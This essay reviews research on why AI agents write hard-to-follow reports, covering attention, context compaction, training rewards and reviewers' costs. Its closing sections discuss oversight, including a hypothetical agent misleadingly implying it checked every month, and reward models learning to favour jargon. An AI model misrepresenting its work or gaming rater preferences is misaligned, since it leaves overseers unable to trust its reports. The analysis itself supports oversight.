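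Researchers could use finished agent sessions to test directly whether a model can tell what its reader knows. Just before the closing message, they would ask one copy of the model which terms on a list the owner would understand. A second copy would write the message without being asked that question. If the first copy marks "ghost-row gate" as a term the owner wouldn't understand and the second uses it anyway, the model had the knowledge and didn't apply it. A third copy could write the message after being shown the first copy's answers, which would show how much a reminder helps.

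## The context window as an explanation

The agent in the shop example could probably have said that the owner had never heard of ghost rows, but it still used the label. The way a model uses its context window may explain why.

### How attention works

Language models combine information from different parts of the window through a calculation called attention. To produce the next token, the model goes through three steps:

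1. It gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is at this point.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights.

The model repeats this many times for each token it produces, with different scores each time. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its weight is

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In a made-up case, the window holds three items, and the agent is about to choose a name for duplicate orders. The owner's request scores 2, a hidden note about "ghost rows" scores 3, and a line of tool output scores 0. These scores give the note 71% of the weight, the request 26% and the tool output under 4%.

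The formula doesn't depend on whether the reader has seen an item. Chat software adds markers that distinguish the user's words from tool results and the model's own text, and a model can learn to use them. But these markers only identify where a text came from and don't record who has read it.

A model can work out who has seen what, as the stories about Bob's coffee and Carla's beer showed. But it has to learn to do this, and then to word its explanations accordingly.

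### Too little attention or too much

"Attention limits" can refer to two opposite problems. According to the weak-attention hypothesis, the model attends too poorly to keep track of what it has told the reader over a long session, so it uses "ghost rows" as if it had already defined the term.

According to the strong-attention hypothesis, the model writes explanations that are hard to follow because it can attend to its private notes as easily as to the owner's words. A person who spent the morning on time zones has forgotten much of the detail by evening, which makes it easier to write as an outsider would. Clark and colleagues similarly contrast human memory, which loses information, with models that can attend fully to a very long context window. They cite evidence that models with artificially limited memory better match how people read, and suggest that full access to the window may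 make models less humanlike.

The hypotheses make different predictions about three things.

Messages should get less clear over a session whether attention is weak or strong. If attention is weak, early messages should be clear because the model has little to lose track of. If attention is strong, messages should get worse as private notes pile up, but even a first reply can be unclear if the model did a lot of reasoning before writing it. Unclear writing after very little work therefore counts against weak attention.

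If weak attention to the context makes explanations hard to follow, larger models should write more clearly, because they tend to handle their input better. If strong attention is the cause, larger models should leak as much material from the context into their explanations as smaller models do, or more, unless training has taught them to hold it back.

If explanations are hard to follow because the context window is too full, cutting almost anything from it should help. If private material has too much influence, only cuts that remove that material should help, and replacing it with neutral text of the same length should work as well as cutting it.

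### What long inputs do to models

Recent models are good at finding a stated fact in a long input but much worse at following something that changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the input describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long series of swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one table ended up.

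At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect scores for finding facts. But on the cups task and two similar ones, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Across the benchmark, scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The tracking tasks came with instructions not to rely on code, but an agent doing real work could write a short program to follow the cups.

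Checking whether an earlier message defined "ghost rows" is a search for a stated fact, so strong models should be able to do it. Tracking what the owner knows is more like following the cups, because the agent may have renamed things or withdrawn an explanation along the way.

*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 become less accurate as inputs grow and make least use of evidence near the middle. A model might therefore be most likely to miss a definition given halfway through a session.

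The content of a long context may harm a model's accuracy more than its length does. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant filler, one model answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences about secret codes, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

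Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100% of the time without such a conflicting sentence and 25 to 52% of the time with at least one. This may be because the weights in the attention formula have to add up to 1, so a conflicting sentence with a high score takes weight from the right sentence, while irrelevant words with low scores take little. In the parts of the models that Liu measured, the right sentence's share of attention fell from 51–77% to 17–31% when similar sentences surrounded it. This share predicted errors far better than input length did.

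The shop session contains competing details like these, with two values for the same total (990 and 940) and two causes for the same fault (time zones and refunds). But Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters. The study also measured attention without changing it, so it doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

### What conversations do to models

Models can also go wrong in conversations far too short to fill the context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long Jay will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

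Laban and colleagues found that the 15 models averaged 90% with complete instructions and 65% with split ones, and that scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. This looks more like too much attention to earlier text than too little. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean.

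Newer models still have the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by up to about 30% when users change what they want during a conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between complete and split instructions. When the instructions were split, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.21 for DeepSeek V3.2.

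Li and colleagues then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the average loss. They rose by 0.22 when the model had to call software functions but fell by 0.13 when it had to write code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts.

In a smaller set of conversations, they also repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the original reply. The short placeholder raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The harm therefore seems to come from the content of the earlier replies rather than their length, as strong attention would predict.

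*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real chats. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of plotting complex data and later asked the model to switch to another. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context window, the model wrote correct code.

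Huang and colleagues found that replacing a model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often produced answers that were as good or better. The answers were about 25% shorter, partly because the models repeated themselves less. Quirks of style also carried over from one reply to the next, which could help keep a label like "ghost rows" in use once it has appeared.

Some evidence does point to weak attention. *MARS-Bench* (2025) gave models the same sports commentary either in one message or spread over 20 turns, and most did worse with 20 turns. It suggests that the markers between turns absorb attention. Top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were an exception, so better models may be less affected.

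These experiments all measured whether replies were correct or useful, not whether an outsider could follow them. In an ordinary chat, the user has already seen everything in the context window except hidden instructions and reasoning.

### When a summary keeps the label and drops the definition

Compaction can make a model lose track even if its attention works perfectly, because the text is no longer in the window. In this invented example, the agent writes to the owner early in the session: "Each refund leaves a second copy of the order. I'll call these copies ghost rows." Two hours later the window is full, and a summary with these entries replaces the history:

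- The correct total is 940, not 990.
- The ghost-row gate is in the second pass.
- Still to do: check the March report for ghost rows.

The owner now asks for a manual, and the agent writes, "The second pass skips ghost rows." Reminding the agent that new readers need a definition of "ghost rows" wouldn't be enough, because the definition is no longer in its context window. The agent would have to reconstruct it from the code or guess.

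No published study seems to count how often this happens. *Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) comes closest. It uses "referential dangling" for compressed text that keeps a relevant sentence but loses the support that sentence depends on. However, it deals with software that shortens text by deleting parts of it, while agents usually write a new summary.

Research on such summaries makes the example plausible. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and what remains can differ from run to run. In a session described in *RecreationWorld* (2026), compaction cut 241,978 tokens to 23,297. The summary kept details such as file paths and pending tasks, but not the full text of a tool result.

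Names probably survive summarisation better than explanations. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed 667 summaries written with the instructions of OpenClaw, a popular agent program. More than half of the 26,881 entries were in a section for exact identifiers. Qualifications can disappear more easily. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend a list of movie titles "as per their request". The summary included only the instruction to send the list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including some the friend hadn't asked for.

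Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent's mistake followed a specific summary entry, and in 22 of those 29, nothing the agent had observed supported the entry. Language models produced these counts by tracing the failures under written rules. Min and Chen used small context windows to force compaction, so the counts don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to compact its history before it knows the next request. In the example, nobody had asked for a manual when the agent wrote the summary, so the definition may not have seemed worth keeping. Later summaries start from earlier ones, so the definition won't come back by itself.

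*You don't need long context* (2026) proposes keeping a full record outside the window and giving the agent a tool to search it. This would preserve the definition, but *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to search. A summary that mentions "ghost rows" without explaining it may also make the term seem established.

A method from *CompAct-Bench* (2026) could measure how often compaction keeps a coined label but drops its definition. An annotator lists what the agent needs from the full history, then checks which items are missing from the compacted version. For this purpose, the list would have to include the definition of every coined label.

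### Testing the hypotheses on unclear writing

Both hypotheses fit the finding that models used fewer difficult constructions in single-prompt essays than in long chats and coding sessions. The blog slhck.info reports compressed phrasing in first replies. That is evidence against weak attention if the model had done little work before replying, but the blog doesn't specify how much it had done.

Zhang's role-play experiment is stronger evidence, because most open-weight models leaked hidden facts even though the scenes were short. In four models, the facts still leaked after four neutral exchanges, at 51 to 71 points. When the speech was in a language the character didn't know, leakage rose by about 16 points. Perhaps the models still attended strongly to the fact, while their attention to the reminder that the character couldn't understand it weakened.

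Leakage also rose with model size in several families of small and medium models, which is evidence against weak attention as the explanation. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt, though these models also write more varied stories, which gives a secret more chances to influence a choice. Telling models to focus on a decoy word partly shifted the leak to the decoy. With Llama 4, a guesser identified the real secret 51% of the time, about chance, and the decoy 71% of the time.

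Yet strong attention doesn't make leakage inevitable. Most of the proprietary models Zhang tested rarely leaked, even though they readily used speech the character could hear. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked at 71 and 78 points in the two main conditions.

Removing the hidden content stopped the leak completely, as strong attention predicts. But this is a weak test of the hypothesis, because no model can repeat a fact it never received. Li and colleagues ran a better test using placeholders matched for length, though they measured task scores rather than clarity of writing.

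Strong attention therefore explains how private material can get into a text, but not why some models keep it out. Neither hypothesis explains why Olmo's instruct model used more rare word sequences than its base model in single-prompt essays, since there was no long session to lose track of and no reasoning notes in the context window.

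## Training rewards as an explanation

The rewards used in post-training may explain part of the difference between Olmo's base and instruct models. A reward can favour unclear wording, for example because raters find technical terms impressive. It can also be unaffected by wording, in which case training does nothing to correct unclear wording the model already produces.

There are at least five versions of this explanation. AI companies publish little about their rewards, so parts of it are guesswork by outsiders.

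### Raters who like jargon

RLHF rewards the answers that raters prefer. If raters prefer answers that sound expert, a reward model trained on their choices will score those answers higher, and the language model will learn to sound expert whether or not readers understand it.

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports nine experiments on this kind of preference, with 6,698 participants. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation restated the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete explanation described each step, starting with the static electricity that crushing produces, and a minimal one fell in between. Cruz and Lombrozo then either added jargon to an explanation or replaced plain words with jargon, as in "Because charged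 leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

The table shows how much the jargon changed the average ratings. Changes of 0.10 or less could be chance.

| Rating and type of change | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying, jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Satisfying, jargon instead of plain words | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensible, jargon added | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
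| Comprehensible, jargon instead of plain words | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Replacing plain words with jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. People also found the circular explanations harder to understand with the jargon.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical terms fill it. For example, readers who are told that scented candles can lead to bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" assume that these mechanisms explain how the candles cause cancer. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, even when the explanation was complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying.

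Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when Cruz and Lombrozo replaced "hydrolysis" with made-up words such as "dryholysis". A rater might therefore be satisfied with "ghost-row gate" without knowing what it means.

The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question about the explanation, and when they had to write an explanation of their own. Writing one lowered their satisfaction with the jargon-laden version by 0.42 points and raised it for the plain version by 0.13. A rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't have to do either task.

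These participants were laypeople reading about science, and they weren't choosing between a model's answers. The results also suggest that jargon would help an answer mainly when the competing answer doesn't explain much either. Participants found circular explanations, even with jargon, about a point less satisfying than complete ones in plain words. A rater would probably prefer a plain account of the duplicate orders to the agent's "ghost-row gate".

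### What reward models learn from raters

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour jargon more than people do. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The answers in each pair differed mainly in the amount of jargon. One plain answer read "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The jargon-heavy version used the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

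Three people judged each pair, and four open reward models scored it. On average, the models' scores conflicted with the human majority's preference on more than half the pairs, which is no better than chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may not be for the jargon itself, since technical answers may also be more thorough. People liked jargon less in the twin answers, where little else differed. The reward models seem to have turned a weak association into a rule. Their disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points with further training on examples in which the answer with jargon loses, which also suggests that their preference for jargon came from the training data.

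The last step of the argument, that training with these rewards makes a language model's writing harder to follow, is the weakest. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a model to test it. They also studied real technical terms, not coined labels, and the leading companies' own reward models may behave differently.

A rater may also fail to notice that an explanation would confuse an outsider. Suppose the prompt asks for a manual for the sales report and mentions that the total used to be 990. A manual that says "940, not 990" makes sense to a rater who has just read the prompt, but not to the shop's next accountant. Comparing two answers can also hide an unclear term, because a rater who reads "duplicate orders" in one answer can guess what "ghost rows" means in the other.

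Asking raters to imagine an outsider might not solve this. Camerer and colleagues paid students to ignore an earnings figure they had seen, but the figure still influenced their guesses. The curse of knowledge may affect RLHF raters in the same way, but this is only an inference, and finding out how many omissions the raters miss would take an experiment.

### A judge that has read the whole session

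Some outsiders suspect that LLM judges have a worse version of the same problem. A judge that receives the whole session, including the tool results and reasoning, can find out what "ghost-row gate" means, so it has no reason to mark the message down for not defining it. A model trained on many such grades may write as though every reader had seen the session.

Such a judge could even reward epistemic leakage. After reading an hour of work on time zones, it might count "timezone drift ruled out" as a sign of thoroughness.

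This is a conjecture, because outsiders don't know what information the companies give their judges. But GPT-5 usually made a similar mistake about Mary and the mouldy chips, so a judge might well grade a message as if the owner had the same information as the judge.

This explanation is weakest in assuming that models will write badly just because training doesn't penalize it. Models learn from human text, in which writers often define their terms, and a judge that ignores definitions wouldn't train them to stop. Something else, such as a penalty on length, would have to make them leave definitions out.

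A developer could test the conjecture by having the same judge grade the same closing messages twice, first with the whole session visible and then with only the message and a description of the reader. If the judge penalizes undefined labels only the second time, its access to the session affects the grades.

Hiding the session might not be enough, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models had no session to read, but their judgments still differed considerably from people's, especially on long or vague answers.

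### When only the result counts

RLVR can reward an agent without checking whether a reader could understand what it wrote. In the shop example, a program could check only that the new total is 940. The agent would then earn the same reward for a clear closing message, an unreadable one or none at all.

Clark and colleagues suggest that this kind of training removes the pressure to communicate, and that limited context windows add pressure to save words. They couldn't observe the training of the leading models, so they tested part of the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

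The model had to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. One description listed "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the thing mailed and "the kids" as the recipients. The model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". A program accepted both, but the first is one token shorter.

The reward for each sentence was

$$R=\text{correct}-\lambda\times\text{number of tokens}$$

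where "correct" is 1 if the sentence had the right content and format, and 0 otherwise. The length penalty $\lambda$ was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1.

For each description, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose all 16 are correct, and half have eight tokens while the other half have nine. With $\lambda=0.01$, the shorter sentences get a reward of 0.92 and the longer ones 0.91. The shorter sentences' reward is only 0.005 above the average, but this advantage recurs throughout training.

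Some runs also had a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those of the original model. Its strength, $\beta$, was 0.04 in those runs and 0 in the rest. Clark and colleagues ran every combination of settings for the two penalties three times, for 24 runs in all.

With a drift penalty, the best balance between two correct sentences is

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{short})}{p(\text{long})}=\ln\frac{p_0(\text{short})}{p_0(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

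where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the original model used both forms equally often and the short one saves one token. With $\beta=0.04$, the balance is 56% short forms at $\lambda=0.01$ and 92% at $\lambda=0.1$. Without a drift penalty there is no such balance, and the shift can continue for as long as training does.

The experiment followed this pattern. The share of short forms rose gradually with the drift penalty and abruptly without it. Clark and colleagues also tested constructions that weren't part of the training:

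| Construction | Relation to training | Shift towards the short form |
|---|---|---|
| "knew (that) the answer was wrong" | Trained | Over 98% short with any length penalty and no drift penalty |
| "the book (that) the professor wrote" | Trained | The same |
| "sure (that) the door was locked" | Closely related | Yes |
| "so (that) we could follow along" | Closely related | Yes |
| "the roof of the old house" or "the old house's roof" | Unrelated | Only without a drift penalty |
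| "ate all (of) the cookies" | Unrelated | Little room, because the original model nearly always chose the short form |
| "left early (in order) to catch the train" | Unrelated | No |
| "it was hit by a falling branch" or "a falling branch hit it" | Unrelated | No |

People tend to include an optional "that" when the words after it are harder to predict, so a model that nearly always drops it no longer follows this pattern.

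Some runs with neither penalty ended up using only short forms, and others only long ones. When a reward ignores wording, a model's style can drift in either direction by chance. That could explain odd wording in one model, but most of the nine larger models that Clark and colleagues studied lean towards compressed wording. A shared push towards brevity would explain that better than chance.

As Clark and colleagues say, the experiment is a proof of concept, and it leaves much of the problem unexplained. "The book the professor wrote" is clear even without "that". The program also rejected any sentence that left out part of the event, so the model could use fewer words but couldn't omit information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a length penalty leads a model to coin labels or leave out context the reader needs.

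The same formula shows how raters' slight preference for jargon could become a strong habit. Reward models usually express a preference as a difference in score, $g$, where the chance that raters choose the higher-scoring answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Even a weak preference for jargon can have a large effect. If raters choose jargon 54.4% of the time, $g$ is about 0.176. Substituting $g$ for $\lambda\Delta$, with $\beta=0.04$, multiplies the odds of using jargon by about 80. A model that used a jargon-laden phrasing one time in ten would then use it nine times in ten. Real training may use a very different drift penalty or stop long before that point.

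### Longer answers and denser sentences

Older research seems to contradict the idea that training pushes models towards brevity. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that RLHF rewards longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models chose the wordier of two otherwise similar answers about 60% of the time.

Clark and colleagues resolve the conflict by linking compression to RLVR instead of RLHF. They argue that human raters have less influence on the wording as companies rely more on rewards that a program can check.

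The two pressures could also act together. Raters may favor reports that make more points, while a length penalty reduces the number of words for each point. A report that goes from 10 points of 20 words each to 20 points of 12 words each grows from 200 words to 240, but each point becomes harder to follow. This would fit the complaints about answers buried under paragraphs of jargon, though nobody has tested it on a leading model.

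### Writing for other models

Agents increasingly write for other models. They instruct helper agents, write documentation that an LLM judge grades, and summarise their own sessions to save context space. Outsiders have suggested that a style suited to these readers carries over into messages for people.

Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, gives a similar account in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026). He says the models after Opus 4.6 wrote less well because their training focused more on mathematics and code, and because they had a lot of practice in writing technical explanations for other models. He considers that practice the main cause of Claudish. Language models have far more working memory than people and pick up subtler information, so a text that suits them can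 seem overpacked to a person.

Kernion traces the problem to training rewards, some of which favour explanations that help a model understand, while others favour explanations that help a person. The more a model trains on mathematics and code, the more its developers have to reward concise, readable explanations to compensate. Kernion says Anthropic found a better balance with Opus 5.5, but doesn't claim that Opus 5.5 writes better than Opus 4.6. The improvement matches what Clark and colleagues found when they compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.

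Kernion is in a position to know how Anthropic trained these models, so this explanation is more than an outsider's guess. But the report gives no data, and Anthropic may have changed several things between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The report also doesn't cover other companies' rewards.

Practice in writing for models explains dense wording better than missing context. A helper agent that starts in a new session hasn't seen the earlier session either. If it fails because nobody told it what the ghost-row gate is, the reward should fall and the writer should learn to define the term. However, a helper agent can often search the code for the answer, and if it is a copy of the same model, it may guess correctly. Training therefore might not penalize a label that another model can work out, even if the shop owner can't.

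### Training on code edits

Another outsider's conjecture is that reports full of labels such as "Revised" and "Retracted" come from habits models learned by fixing code. A good bug fix is often a small change that leaves the rest of the program alone. A model that learned this might treat a report the same way and patch the old version when the reader needs a fresh one.

The only evidence is the resemblance between the two behaviours, and a model should partly learn the opposite from code edits. A programmer who fixes a faulty line replaces it, and the new line doesn't mention the old one. Commit messages and pull request descriptions are a more likely source of the habit, because they are written to compare the new version with the old.

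A model may also remark on earlier versions of a document for a reason unrelated to code. A user who points out a mistake expects to hear that the model has corrected it, and the model may put that reply into the document instead of the chat. To test whether training on code edits causes the remarks, developers could have copies of a model saved before and after that training revise the same reports. Annotators would then count the remarks about earlier versions in each copy's revisions.

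### How a habit spreads beyond its reward

Several of these explanations work only if a habit rewarded in one task spreads to messages written for people. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one verbal habit spread this way.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The models were using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

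OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks that did and didn't mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training mentions of the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

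OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can reinforce such a habit. Some of the outputs that earn high rewards contain goblins, and developers reuse model outputs as examples in later training, so the next model is trained on more goblins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many of them in GPT-5.5's training examples.

This is strong evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit and that the habit can spread beyond the setting it came from. But a stray mention of goblins rarely makes a text hard to understand. Also, the same words spread to new settings in this case, whereas Clark and colleagues' small model mostly didn't extend its preference for brevity to unrelated constructions. A stock word like "load-bearing" could spread as "goblin" did, but "slim-scan" belongs to a single task, so the model would have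 to carry over the habit of coining labels instead of the word itself.

OpenAI's audit could be adapted to test this. A company could take outputs for the same tasks, some with undefined labels and some without, and check which outputs each of its rewards scored higher. If a reward consistently favoured undefined labels, it would be a likely cause. If none did, something else must have caused them, though the rewards might still have failed to discourage them.

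## What unclear writing costs the people who check AI work

If training doesn't correct a model's unclear writing, the people who check its work have to cope with it. In software, many of these people review pull requests, which was already hard before agents arrived. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2013 study at Microsoft which found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

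### How reviewers respond to different agents

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared how people responded to five coding agents, using the same 33,596 pull requests as Pham and Ghaleb. They recorded 11 features of each request. Four describe the size of the change, and one is whether the title follows a common format. The other six are the length of the description and how densely it uses headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases.

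| Agent | Typical requests | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists, small changes | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long text with emojis, large changes | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, many commits | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long text with code blocks, large changes | 43.0% | 13 hours |

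Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear structure may help reviewers understand a change faster, but they warn, with good reason, that their study can't show cause and effect. Codex makes smaller changes than the other agents, and people may give it easier tasks. Cursor uses few headings and drew the largest share of negative comments, yet it had the second-highest merge rate. If structure helped reviewers get started, it should affect how soon they first comment, but the choice of agent accounted for less than 2% of the variation in that time.

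Codex's median of about a minute is also too short for much reviewing. Many users had probably looked at the change before they opened the request, in which case the merge rate is weak evidence about the description. None of the 11 features measures whether a reader could follow the text. Putting a heading above "Ghost-row gate now applied in the second pass" would count as better structure but would not make the sentence clearer.

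To show that wording matters, an experimenter would have to give different reviewers the same code change with different descriptions.

### Measured effects on time and understanding

No published study seems to have measured how clear and unclear descriptions affect code review. The largest measured effect concerns false descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found 406 pull requests, out of 23,247, whose descriptions matched the code badly. Projects merged 28% of these and 80% of the rest. Those that were merged took 56 hours on average, compared with 16 hours for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

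However, 234 of the 406 came from Copilot, and projects merged only eight of those. Some were probably unfinished, since the paper advises reviewers to look for empty changes and "work in progress" markers, and a good description wouldn't get an empty change merged. Without Copilot, the merge rates are 62% and 83%.

Agents' code seems to need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although agents' pull requests were merged faster on average. Neither figure isolates the effect of unclear writing, because a question about what "ghost-row gate" means and a suggestion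 for better code each add one comment.

Leaving out reasons may also cause problems. Rabbi and colleagues cite earlier work in which commit messages that omit the reason for a change were associated with more defects and fewer accepted changes. Most of that research is about messages written by people.

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), which varied how much explanation reviewers got. The study showed 34 people real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations attached to particular lines. The amount of explanation made no significant difference to how long people took, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

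Readers may also not notice how much effort a text takes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs with and without help from Google's Gemini. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly with Gemini's help, but they didn't rate the work as harder. They also didn't understand the programs any better, although most scores were already too high to improve much.

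That experiment tested the use of an assistant, which includes writing prompts and checking answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unclear writing. Researchers could use the buzzer to compare a clear report with an unclear one, and they might detect a difference that a questionnaire would miss.

### What reviewers complain about

In July 2026 Willison quoted the programmer Kenton Varda, who had just banned AI-written change descriptions from a team. The descriptions listed details that Varda could see in the code and left out the broader explanation needed to understand it. Normcore Tech objects to padding such as "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices", where "Bumped dependencies" would do. Its author also refuses to read text that the sender hasn't read. If many reviewers do the same, useful descriptions will go unread too.

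These are individual complaints, but Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries found similar concerns. Respondents wanted AI-written requests to come with a reason that fitted the project, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and look after the code, but they didn't reject such requests on principle. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to do the work, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can carry this debt, as the owner's sales report did. The survey relied on imagined scenarios and people's accounts of their own behaviour, so it can't show how many hours of work the debt adds.

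### The safety argument for clear writing

Some people interested in AI safety think more is at stake than reviewers' time. Their argument makes three claims:

1. People can supervise more capable systems if those systems explain themselves.
2. Clear explanations keep human oversight useful for longer.
3. Once a model writes clearly, a misleading report is stronger evidence that the model is untruthful.

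An agent does more than anyone can check in full, so its supervisor relies on a report written by the agent or by another model that watched it. Supervisors can't spot a problem in a report they can't understand. As the work gets harder to understand, the reports have to improve to keep the supervisor as well informed as before. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the reports are true and include what matters.

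Whether oversight stays useful depends on how long checking takes. In a made-up case, a checker finds a serious fault in one job out of 50, and each fault would have wasted 20 hours. Checking then saves an average of 24 minutes per job. If each report takes 30 minutes to understand, the company loses time by checking and will be tempted to stop. If the reports are clear and take ten minutes each, checking is worthwhile even if the agent improves and only one job in 100 has a fault.

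Clear reports could also have the opposite effect, because people hand over more work to an agent they can understand. AI might then spread faster into jobs that nobody supervises closely. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

A misleading statement is weaker evidence of dishonesty when its wording is unclear. Suppose an agent tells a shop owner "All months reconciled through the gate", and the owner concludes that it checked every month, when it checked only March. The agent may have misrepresented its work, or it may have meant that the filter it calls "the gate" now applies to every month. If it had written "I checked every month", bad wording could not explain the false claim.

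A report can also mislead because the model made an honest mistake. Let $d$ be the number of reports that mislead because the model misrepresented what it knew, $u$ the number that mislead through unclear wording, and $e$ the number that contain honest mistakes. The chance that a misleading report is untruthful is then

$$\frac{d}{d+u+e}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 5 mislead deliberately ($d$), 45 mislead because they are unclear ($u$), and 20 mislead because of honest mistakes ($e$). The chance that a misleading report is deliberate is then 5 in 70, or 7%. If clearer writing reduces $u$ to 5, the chance rises to 5 in 30, or 17%. If there were no honest mistakes, the same change would raise it from 10% to 50%. So clearer writing makes a misleading report more likely to be deliberate, but how much more depends on how often the model makes honest mistakes.

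### A clear report can be false

"I checked every month" is equally clear whether or not the agent did. A clarity test would score the true and false versions the same, so choosing models that do well on it wouldn't select for honesty. It might even do harm if graders prefer a smooth reassurance to an awkward truth.

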